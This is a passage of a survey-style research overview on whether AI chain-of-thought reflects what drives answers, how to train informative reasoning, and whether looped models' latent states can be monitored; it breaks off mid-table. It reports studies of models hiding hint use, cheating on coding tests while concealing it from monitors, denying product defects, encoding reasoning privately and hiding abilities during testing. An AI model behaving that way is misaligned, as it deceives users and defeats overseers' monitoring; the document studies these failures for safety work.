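Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. Suppose a model normally answers C to a chemistry question, but switches to B when the user says they think it's B. The hint has probably influenced the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The study used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent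 of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hint for lack of space.

Young ran the same kinds of hint on 12 open models and found much more variation. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer.

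These percentages depend partly on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on hints from a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more than chance would predict. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The percentages also depend on whether one checks the reasoning or the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which fits OpenAI's finding that models disclosed less in their replies than in their reasoning.

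For safety, it matters most which influences models leave out of their written reasoning, and the evidence on this is mixed. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. That pattern would be good for monitoring. But Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, and those models mentioned the exploit less than 2 percent of the time. The OpenAI model that wrote "Let's hack" was much more open about a similar kind of cheating. The models may differ simply in their habits.

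### When the model needs the text

A model can use most of these hints with almost no work. If a user says the answer is B, the model only has to copy a letter, which it can do in one forward pass. METR tried hints that took more effort. For example, a question might come with a formula that gives the position of the right answer but is too long for the model to compute without writing down some of the calculation.

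Clues like these gave a different result. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. METR had changed the measure as well as the clues. It tested whether a monitor could detect the clue's use, which doesn't require the model to admit that the clue decided its answer. The experiment therefore tests monitorability more than strict faithfulness.

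*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) uses a distinction from Emmons and colleagues that explains much of this. Text can be computation, which the model needs to reach the result, or rationalisation, which the model doesn't need and may write after it has in effect decided. Current models tend to report their steps accurately when the text is computation, but not reliably when it is rationalisation. One chain of thought can contain both. In the terms of Scalena and colleagues, the text before the commitment boundary is mostly computation, and much of what follows may be rationalisation.

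METR's result is compatible with the medical cases, where models that needed their written reasoning still didn't mention the influence of the patient's sex. Taking the patient's sex into account probably required no writing, whereas using METR's clues did. Whether an influence appears in the reasoning depends on whether the model must write to act on it, not on how hard the whole task is.

Even then, the text may be difficult to monitor on hard tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability scores, whereas one would expect higher scores if needing the text were enough to make it monitorable. It also found that models whose reasoning was easy to monitor often attended less to that reasoning when they wrote the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to causal dependence, but this finding is a reason not to treat a high monitorability score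 as proof that the answer depends on the text.

An incomplete account can still be useful because a monitor doesn't need to know everything that went into an answer. If a model spends forty pages debugging a program and mentions once that it will delete the security logs, the monitor needs only that one line, and the other pages could be padding or rationalisation. The line needn't even have caused the deletion, since it would be just as useful a warning if the model had already decided to delete the logs before writing it. A full and accurate record of the debugging would be almost worthless to the monitor if it left out the plan to delete the logs.

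Schulz turns this into a two-part argument that a model is safe to use. The developer first tests the model without written reasoning and shows that it can't cause a catastrophe that way, then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made a catastrophe possible. The argument still holds if the model writes irrelevant text or does harmless work in its internal states. It fails if the model becomes dangerous without written reasoning or learns to disguise the steps it needs, and a model might also hide either ability during testing.

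### Training text to be informative

Developers have mostly tried to protect written reasoning by not rewarding or penalising its content, because penalising bad thoughts taught OpenAI's model to hide them. A newer idea is to reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model will do, without revealing to the model what a monitor is looking for.

Information theory gives a way to measure this. Write X for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and Y for the output. Uncertainty about the output is its entropy, H, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that the chain of thought carries about the output, beyond what the prompt already gives away, is:

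I(C;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

Suppose a model is given a coding task and can produce only two outputs, an honest program or one that cheats. Given only the prompt, each is equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. After reading the chain of thought, an ideal reader is about 97 percent sure which program will follow, and the uncertainty falls to 0.2 bits. The text therefore carries 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about the output. If the text were equally likely to appear before either program, it would carry no information about the output, even if it sounded sensible.

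*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) shows that monitoring requires this quantity to be above zero and that the monitor must also be able to extract the information. A private code could carry the same 0.8 bits and still leave a human reader with a 50 percent chance of guessing the answer.

Most of the same researchers later built a separate training stage around the measure. In *Monitorability is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have the model produce several chains of thought for each prompt, each with its own output. They calculate how probable each output is after its own chain and after each of the others. Suppose one of four outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the output is 3.2 times as probable after its own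 chain as it is on average. The reward is the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.7 bits, divided by the output's length. If the output were equally probable after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

The method has two safeguards. It gives no extra reward to chains already in the top quarter for informativeness, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, so it can't easily raise its score by giving old words new private meanings. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one.

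Anwar and colleagues first tried this on models whose reasoning had become less useful because of other training. One was a coding model that had learned to pass visible tests by cheating and to hide the cheating from a monitor. Another was a customer service model that denied product defects after being trained on invented documents describing such concealment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning.

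| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Share of it the monitor caught before | Share caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

False alarms on the coding model rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent, and the share of its programs that were genuinely correct rose from 11 to 49 percent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because when the coding model was rewarded for length alone, the monitor caught 3.9 percent of the cheating. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained, and the model had mostly changed its behaviour instead of admitting to cheating. When the researchers swapped chains of thought between the old and new versions, the new chains led even the old version to write correct code.

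In a third case, they had trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete. On graduate science questions, the new training recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 percent of the lost monitorability.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately degraded. The researchers gave harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and asked monitors to predict from part of its reasoning whether its answer would be safe. They scored the monitors by averaging their accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. On three sets of requests, the method raised one monitor's score from 64 to 75 percent, 68 to 73 percent and 65 to 70 percent.

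It is less clear that training made these models' answers depend more on their reasoning. Using the test from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Anwar and colleagues measured the share of chains with at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by a set amount. For GPT-OSS-120B without the earlier shortening, the share rose from 41.9 to at most 45.5 percent, well within the margin of error. Tests that cut the reasoning short found that it had more causal influence on the answers after training in the coding and customer service models, but not on the harmful requests. On those requests, the monitors improved because the text had become less misleading. Before training, the model more often wrote a plan to comply and then didn't carry it out.

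Text in a chain of thought can be informative about the answer without influencing it. For example, an early sentence may settle the answer, and three pages of commentary may then reflect it. A reader could learn a lot about the output from those pages, but deleting them wouldn't change the output. A language model computes its output from the prompt and the text, so if swapping one whole chain for another changes the likely output, something in the chain has influence. The reward doesn't measure whether that influence comes from the reasoning or from a single word. Anwar and colleagues checked one version of this worry by removing places where the model had copied its answer into the reasoning, and the gains in monitorability hardly changed.

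By definition, the text also can't carry more information about an output than there is uncertainty about that output given the prompt. If a model cheated in exactly the same way every time it saw a certain prompt, H(Y|X) would be zero, and admitting the cheating would earn no more reward than leaving it out. Real outputs vary in their wording, so the uncertainty is rarely zero, but the reward does little to encourage a model to reveal a habit that never varies.

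It is also unknown how long the benefits last. Developers usually train models in several stages, and later training for speed or accuracy could undo the gains, just as the shortening did. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the improvement would survive such training or a model's deliberate attempts to evade its monitors. They expect both kinds of robustness to become harder to ensure as models learn to do more without writing.

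## Does a looped model's answer depend on its latent reasoning?

Some developers of looped models argue that a model's answer must depend on its latent reasoning, whereas a written chain of thought can be a justification added afterwards. Their reason is that the model computes each token from the state that the last loop produces.

This is true, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on latent reasoning. The final state may depend very little on the earlier loops, and the loops may be doing something other than reasoning.

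### The argument for Ouro

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, which presents Ouro, a family of open models that run all their layers four times for each token. They call a reasoning process faithful if its steps are correct and changing the steps would change the answer. They write that in Ouro "the causal path to the answer is this latent trajectory", and that any text decoded along the way is only a readout of it.

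To test this, Zhu and colleagues used pairs of questions from Quora. The model had to decide whether both questions asked the same thing, which is often debatable. For example, one pair asks how to prepare for India's Union Public Service Commission and how to prepare for the civil service. They reasoned that if a model's thinking merely justifies a decision it has already made, the answer shouldn't change while it thinks.

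For comparison, the researchers tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in text. A simple probe predicted its eventual answer with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the researchers concluded that its written reasoning hardly affected the result. Ouro's answers changed between loops. On 1,000 pairs, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's answer after loop 2 matched its answer after loop 3 only 55.1 percent of the time and its answer after loop 4 only 36.1 percent. Probes on the state at the end of one loop also couldn't reliably predict the next loop's answer.

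These results show that the later loops affect the answers, but they don't meet Zhu and colleagues' starting definition of faithfulness, which requires changing the steps. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process" and had to rely on observation instead. The answers would also keep changing if each loop computed them anew without using the previous loop's conclusion.

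The 36.1 percent agreement is also oddly low, since two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree about half the time. This suggests that many answers switched in the same direction, perhaps because the early loops favoured "yes" and the later ones "no". Such a shift needn't involve any reasoning about the individual questions.

The comparison with written reasoning also used a task that favours Ouro. A model can probably judge in a single forward pass whether two short questions match, and Boppana and colleagues found that written reasoning matters least on tasks like that.

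### Three kinds of dependence

To say that an answer depends on latent reasoning can mean any of three things:

- **It depends on the final state.** This is true of every looped model by construction, and of ordinary transformers too.
- **It depends on earlier states.** If someone changed the state partway through and let the model carry on, the answer would change.
- **It depends on steps of reasoning.** The earlier states contain something like an intermediate result, and later loops use it to reach the answer.

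Only an intervention can test whether the answer depends on earlier states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) formally defines such a test. It replaces the state h_t at step t with another state, computes every later state from it by the model's usual rule, and compares the new answer with the original.

Even a large effect wouldn't show that the state contained reasoning. Damaging a state that held only a copy of the question would also change the answer, by leading the model to solve the wrong problem.

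### A loop that corrects itself

A very simple loop shows how an answer can depend completely on the final state and hardly at all on an earlier one. Let the prompt be a number x and the state a number s. Each loop halves the state and adds the prompt:

s_t = 0.5 s_(t−1) + x

The loop approaches 2x from any starting point, because halving 2x and adding x gives 2x again. After eight loops, the state is:

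s_8 = s_0/256 + 1.992x

The starting state has little effect on the final state. A change at step 2 halves at each of the six remaining steps, so only 0.5⁶, or 1/64, of it remains at the end. The table shows the case where x is 3 and the loop starts from zero.

| Step | No change | Someone adds 8 to the state at step 2 | Someone changes the prompt from 3 to 5 after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 12.50 | 4.50 |
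| 3 | 5.25 | 9.25 | 7.25 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 7.63 | 8.63 |
| 6 | 5.91 | 6.41 | 9.66 |
| 8 | 5.98 | 6.10 | 9.91 |

Adding 8 to the state changes the result by only 0.125, while changing the prompt moves the loop towards 10 instead. The later loops are still necessary, because stopping after the first would give 3 instead of about 6. Stopping early and editing the state therefore test different things, and a model can be sensitive to one but not the other.

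A loop may work in steps even if it undoes an edit. For example, in a spreadsheet that recalculates several times, cell A might hold the question, with B calculated from A and C from B. If you overwrite B once, the next recalculation restores it, and the one after that restores C. The edit disappears even though C is always calculated from B. To see that dependence in the final result, you would have to overwrite B at every recalculation.

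Huginn also receives the prompt again on every loop, and its state settles in much the same way. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that without this repeated input, the state can drift away from the prompt over many loops. *FlyingStart* (2026) shows that the starting state mainly affects how long Huginn takes to settle. Huginn needed fewer loops for the same accuracy when each token's starting state was closer to its end state.

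Other looped models read the prompt only once, and after that only the state holds information about it. In a simple example, the state starts at s_0 = x and each loop adds 1, so a change to the state at step 2 reaches the end in full. Such a loop can't shrink every change, because that would also shrink the differences between prompts, and the model would eventually give every question the same answer.

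### Editing the state of real models

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls the two designs "re-read loops" and "carry loops", and applies five methods to eight open models. Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae reread the prompt, while LoopUS and the four versions of Ouro carry it in the state.

One experiment added random noise to the starting state at the last prompt position. With noise four times the size of the state, every carry model wrote broken or unrelated text. Even with noise fifty times the size of the state, the re-read models were about as likely as before to write fluent text or refuse a request, although their wording often changed.

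This confirms that carry loops depend on their starting state, but the starting state holds the prompt, not reasoning. The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning in re-read loops, because it only replaced one random starting state with another.

Noise disrupted the carry models' safety behaviour before it disrupted their language. With noise twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25 percent of safety-related requests, down from 73 percent. Most of the 73 answers that changed were not harmful. Only 12 complied with the harmful request, and many of the others answered a harmless misreading of it.

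In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) made more precise edits in the middle of the loops. In Huginn, they left the state alone and changed one word of the prompt that the model rereads. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including some where they changed the prompt only at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops. The simple loop responds to a changed prompt in the same way. This result means that Huginn's state is closer to a running recalculation than to a store of finished results.

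One experiment edited the latent state of Ouro-2.6B directly. It used questions whose answers depend on an unstated concept, such as a country, and replaced that concept with another inside the model. The edit counted as a success if the answer changed to fit the new concept.

| Loops edited in Ouro-2.6B | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
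| 4 only | 25% |

When the edit to loop 2 alone failed, it had usually worked at first. The new answer typically ranked seventh among the model's candidates at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44th by loop 4 while the original returned to first. As with the spreadsheet, the edit lasted better when the researchers repeated it in every remaining loop. Edits to loop 4 alone failed because the original answer was already too far ahead.

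Ouro can repair an edit although it reads the prompt only once, probably because later loops can still use information from the states at the other words in the prompt. Deleting one concept from the state in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but deleting the ten components that best reconstructed each state left only six of them correct. Deleting ten random components did little harm. Ouro's answers therefore depend on its earlier states, but a test that deletes only one concept can miss this.

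### Taking the latent steps away

Researchers can also remove latent steps, which is easiest in models such as Coconut that use vectors in place of written steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, a similar model that learns by matching some of its internal states to those of a model that reasons in text. Each model used six vectors per question. The researchers cut the sequence short after zero to five vectors and checked whether the answer changed.

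On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with none of their six vectors as with all of them. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47 and 98 percent of their written steps. On grade-school maths problems, the latent models needed some of their vectors, but a smaller share than the text models needed of their steps.

Coconut had nevertheless beaten ordinary models on one of those sets of logic puzzles. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps, or after latent steps. With the same training behind all three methods, latent reasoning did almost no better on the puzzles than answering immediately. The original gain had apparently come from training on worked solutions rather than from the latent vectors.

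Even on the maths problems, these models gained little from the vectors. Latent reasoning beat answering immediately by 5.9 percentage points in one of the four models and by 0.9 in another, and did slightly worse in the other two. A model may therefore come to rely on latent steps because its training always supplied them, even though different training would have let it do about as well without them.

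In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with two added controls. One replaced Coconut's vectors with filler tokens, as Hao and colleagues' control did, so nothing passed from one latent step to the next. The other kept the vectors but shuffled the order of Coconut's training stages. All four models started from GPT-2.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Logic puzzles, latent steps removed | Maths | Maths, latent steps removed |
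|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's drop on maths is strong evidence that its answers depend on the vectors, but the drop is larger than the benefit they provide. A GPT-2 model trained to answer these problems immediately gets about 16 percent right, twice what Coconut scored without the vectors it was trained with. The version with mixed stages improved without them, perhaps because its training had left it able to write out the steps instead.

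A model may use a latent step yet give the same answer when that step is removed, since it could have a backup route. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran the models on one question while copying in parts of their state from another. On the logic puzzles, copying in the vectors recovered none of the other question's answer. On maths, copying in all the vectors together recovered more of that answer than copying in any other part of the state, for both Coconut and CODI. The researchers conclude that latent steps influence answers to varying degrees, and that it is a mistake to ask only whether a model uses them.

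Aswal and colleagues also tested a popular explanation of how Coconut works. Hao and colleagues had seen signs that Coconut's vectors represent several paths through a puzzle at once and gradually give more weight to those that lead to the goal. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the model with filler tokens, where no vector carries information forward, so the pattern, though real, can't be what distinguishes Coconut.

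A latent step's effect on the answer also depends on its position. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) copied a state from one short problem into another with a different intermediate result. Copying at the first latent vector made the model give the source problem's answer 80.1 percent of the time, but copying at the fifth did so only 0.5 percent of the time. By then the information had evidently reached the answer by some other route, and the last vectors mattered little.

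Loops that repeat layers can sometimes be skipped as well. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a 12-loop model in which a small added component predicts the state after loop 11 from the state after loop 1, so only the first and last loops have to run. This shortcut predicted ordinary text better than using an equally large component to read out an answer after the first loop. In another model, Inkling, running the last loop improved accuracy on questions that required combining three facts. The final state has to contain the right information, but the model doesn't always have to go through every intermediate state to reach it.

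### When the answer settles

If the first loop already settles the answer, the answer can't depend on reasoning in later loops. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded which token each model would have produced after every loop, and when that token stopped changing. In six of the eight models, the first loop settled between 76 and 89 percent of the answer's tokens. Most of the later change in the models' probabilities only made an already chosen token more likely. Huginn was the exception, settling 33 percent of tokens in its first loop and taking between 8 and 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90 percent.

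Harder problems didn't make the models change their choices more often. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition maths. Huginn was again a partial exception, because on simple arithmetic it changed its choice more often when the numbers had more digits.

These averages include many tokens that any model could predict, such as the second half of a common word. The few that are harder to predict may be the ones that matter. Even if the first loop gets 85 of every 100 tokens right, errors in the other 15 can ruin a solution. This would explain why Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version depends so heavily on its later loops. According to Zhu and colleagues, it solved 19 percent of a set of olympiad problems with one loop, 69 percent with two and 76 percent with four. With eight loops, twice as many as in training,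 it solved only 39 percent.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied when a much smaller model, with 30 million parameters, settles on an answer. The model learned 2,000 invented facts and answered questions that required chaining up to ten of them. The right answer typically first ranked first after one loop when the question needed one fact, and after four loops when it needed nine or ten. The change was sudden, with the gap between the model's two leading candidates widening far more in that loop than in the loops around it.

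Lam-Muir calls this "ignition" and locates it at the readout, where the model turns its state into a choice of token. The intermediate facts never became readable there. Since longer chains took more loops, the earlier loops evidently contributed something, but the experiment doesn't show what. Lam-Muir also didn't test whether the model uses the sudden change. That would require forcing the model to answer just before and just after it.

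### Are the steps reasoning?

The best evidence that loops can carry out steps of reasoning comes from small models trained on tasks where each step has one correct result. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models a shuffled list of arrows linking 16 nodes in a ring, and asked which node they would land on after following the arrows for a given number of hops. Their main model ran its four layers eight times and read the prompt only once. In most training runs, it advanced about one hop per loop. Models with fewer loops than hops learned to fit several hops into each loop.

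Then they copied the model's state from a second question, with the same ring but a different starting node, into the middle of its run on the first. The model finished the second question's walk. Two of three trained copies always gave the second question's answer if the transfer came after loop 2 or later. The third did so only from loop 6 on.

That result has two possible explanations. The state might have contained the current node, and the model continued from there. Or it might have contained broader information, such as the second question's starting node, from which the model could work out the answer again. A stricter test takes the state from a question with a different ring. A model that simply reads its current node from the state should continue from that node along the arrows of its own ring. Only one of five trained copies did so, and no model with two layers and 16 loops did.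 The answer clearly depended on the earlier states, but it is less certain that those states simply recorded the current step.

Two other experiments on small models give stronger evidence of reasoning. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), exchanging a single state in the middle of a 32-step calculation made the rest of the run follow the other input exactly, in all 237 pairs tested in each of ten models. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) replaced only the part of the state that represented an intermediate entity in a chain of ten facts. By loop 5, the model gave the answer that the new entity implied in 77 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the timing of the edit. Because the edit targeted an intermediate result, this experiment comes closest to showing that later loops reason from that result.

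However, training on a step-by-step task doesn't guarantee a step-by-step solution. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that looped models reached correct answers although researchers couldn't recover many of the correct intermediate values from the models' states. The models may have found shortcuts or stored the values in a form that the researchers didn't look for. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), only one of three latent-reasoning designs clearly searched a network of links step by step, and it covered more than one link at a time.

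The most detailed evidence for models trained on ordinary text comes from *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026). Mu and Wang told Ouro who owned each of four boxes and what colour each box contained, then asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" To answer, the model has to find Bob's box and then its colour. After one loop, the larger Ouro model correctly answered nearly all questions that needed only one of these facts, but 65 percent of those that needed both. After three loops, it correctly answered 99.5 percent of the questions that needed both.

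Mu and Wang then intervened on the model's queries, the vectors that determine which parts of the earlier text it attends to. They copied the queries from loop 3 into loop 1 at the position where the answer begins. This corrected loop 1's answers to 97 percent of the questions that it had got wrong and loop 3 had got right. Copying queries from an unrelated question corrected 21 percent, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours.

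The queries might have carried either the finished answer or the intermediate result, Bob's box. Mu and Wang tested this by substituting queries from another scene, in which Bob had a different box. In 48 percent of cases, the model gave the colour that this different box held in the current scene, as it would if the queries carried the box. It gave the other scene's answer in only 8 percent. This suggests that later loops use the intermediate result to look up the next fact. In another 35 percent of cases, though, the model gave the current scene's colour from the line where the answer had stood in the other scene, so it may also have been following positions in the text.

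On natural questions, the effect was weaker in the larger Ouro model and absent in the smaller one, and exchanging queries no longer redirected the answer through a new intermediate result.

Arithmetic gives even less support. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) looked for an unwritten intermediate sum in Ouro-1.4B and found weak signs of one. Replacing the part of the state that seemed to encode the sum changed the answer in 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum. When Ouro answered grade-school maths problems without writing any steps, its accuracy rose from 6.5 percent after one loop to 23 percent after four. Almost all of that gain came in loop 2, which also improved results on tests with no arithmetic. Extra loops can therefore improve answers without the model performing the hidden calculation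 one might expect.

### From small models to large ones

The models whose loops most clearly carry out steps are tiny, and their training encouraged this in unusual ways. Sesodia and colleagues, whose largest model had about 26 million parameters, point out that their task has a correct node at every hop and includes walks of every length in training, unlike ordinary text. Huginn and Ouro learned from ordinary text, but they have at most 3.5 billion parameters, and they differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell which feature makes one repair its state and the other recalculate it from the prompt. Training models that differ only in whether they reread the prompt would help to settle this.

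Larger models might depend on their later loops less or more than small models do. They can do more in a single loop, so they might reach more of their answers early. Or they might learn to use the loops for longer chains of steps than small models can manage. Outside researchers can't test this on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra because they can't edit the models' internal states.

These experiments also cover only short computations, usually the loops behind a single token or a brief answer. When a looped model writes a chain of thought, each token depends on the model's final state for that token, but the final answer need not depend on what the text says. None of the experiments examined the kind of latent step that matters most for safety, such as a decision to cheat that a model reaches in one loop and acts on in a later one.

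## Can people read latent reasoning?

People can read some latent reasoning, but mostly in small models solving problems whose steps researchers already know. The case for latent reasoning depends on people being able to read it, because even a state that fully determines the answer is little use to an overseer who can't tell what it contains.

### How decoders work

A decoder is any tool that turns internal states into something people can read. The simplest is the logit lens. A model normally picks its next token by comparing its last vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison early, using a state from the middle of the computation:

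1. Multiply each number in the state by the matching number in a token's vector, and add up the results to get that token's score.
2. Do the same for every other token.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities and list the highest.

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the state is (2, 1) and the vectors for "30", "40" and "cat" are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), the scores are 6, 2 and −1. "30" then gets about 98 percent of the probability, so a reader might guess that the model has just calculated 30.

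The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent things in the same way as the last one. This is a poor assumption for the early layers of ordinary transformers. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that looped models suit the method better, because every loop ends at the same place in the network as the last loop.

The Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers. Anthropic researchers describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They calculate how a tiny change to a state would affect the model's final states, at that position and later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a grid of numbers, J, for each layer. The lens then computes:

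probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the state, W contains the vectors for all the tokens, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged.

A probe tests a state h for one property, such as whether the model is relying on a hint. Researchers collect states from many runs, label each run yes or no, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for runs labelled yes and low for runs labelled no. Then they test the probe on new states. Probes take little compute and can detect properties that no single word describes. But they need labelled examples, they find only what researchers thought to look for, and they may detect information that the model stores but never uses.

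Other decoders write sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives a state in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. If a reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained useful information about the state.

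The researchers score the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average state)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The decoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be honest or even readable. The witness and the artist could agree on a code in which "kind eyes" means a scar. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the decoder on ordinary summaries written by another model. They also tested for codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

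### Looking for the steps

In 2025, Lu and colleagues looked for readable steps in Huginn, using the logit lens and the model's own output stage. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Lu's team found no clear latent chain of thought, and the readings oscillated and depended on which part of the model they came from. Wang and Reid found that another tool, the Jacobian lens, broke down at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked across only about two loops in Huginn. Huginn may store its steps in a form these tools can't read, or it may not work in steps at all.

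Coconut and CODI, which use vectors in place of written steps, are easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the example of a problem that asks how long Carmen takes to solve three crosswords and eight sudokus, at 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku. In a small Coconut model, the logit lens showed 3 and 10 at one vector and 30 at the next. Two vectors later it showed 5 and 8, then 40, and finally the answer, 70. The lens rarely shows operators such as "×", so a reader has to work out which operations connect the numbers.

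To measure how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector. They worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared before its result and counting numbers in the question as available. In four models, they found at least one complete correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of right answers, but only 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones. For comparison, they also searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length, and the best match among these appeared in only 2 to 8 percent of cases.

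The highest figures depend on taking some numbers from the question instead of the latent vectors. When the researchers required every number to appear in the latent vectors, the smaller Coconut model still scored 65 percent on the problems it answered correctly, but the other three models fell to between 8 and 17 percent. Those three mostly stored the results of calculations, not the numbers that went into them.

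This search also requires the correct solution in advance, which an overseer usually doesn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method, in which they guessed the calculation behind each number and tested the guess by changing the question. For instance, if one vector appears to contain 3 × 10 = 30, changing three crosswords to four should turn the 30 into 40. They ran three such tests per step. In the smaller Coconut model, they found a full solution for 93 percent of right answers when each step had to pass one test, and for 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The rates for the larger Coconut model were up to 49 percentage points lower.

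Both methods worked less well on wrong answers, where an overseer might most want an explanation. A missing solution could suggest that the answer is wrong, but it wouldn't show what the model had done instead. The models may be readable because they learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models that learn latent reasoning during their initial training, with less guidance from text, may be harder to read.

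Decoding the expected numbers from latent steps doesn't prove that those steps produced the answer. Aswal and colleagues decoded correct intermediate results more often from their model with filler tokens than from CODI, although the filler tokens pass nothing from one step to the next. In every model they tested, the order of the decoded numbers matched the order of the written steps much less closely later in the solution.

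### Monitoring the two kinds of reasoning

An overseer may not need to read every step to notice misbehaviour. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*. They trained versions of the same billion-parameter model to answer immediately, reason in text, or reason latently. The two latent versions were CODI and SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to turn each vector back into a written step.

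The models answered grade-school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense. In some prompts, the user hinted at the correct answer by suggesting it. A model counted as relying on the hint only if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint, so they couldn't check whether the answer had changed.

Some models followed hints more readily than others, so the researchers trained all of them to follow hints. They then compared several monitors. One read the available text, which for latent models was decoded with the logit lens. Another was a probe on the model's states as it gave the answer. The scores below give the chance that a monitor ranks a random case where the model relied on a hint above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first figure in each cell is for questions like those the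 monitor learned from and is calculated from the reported change. The second is for a new set of questions.

| Reasoning before the answer | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
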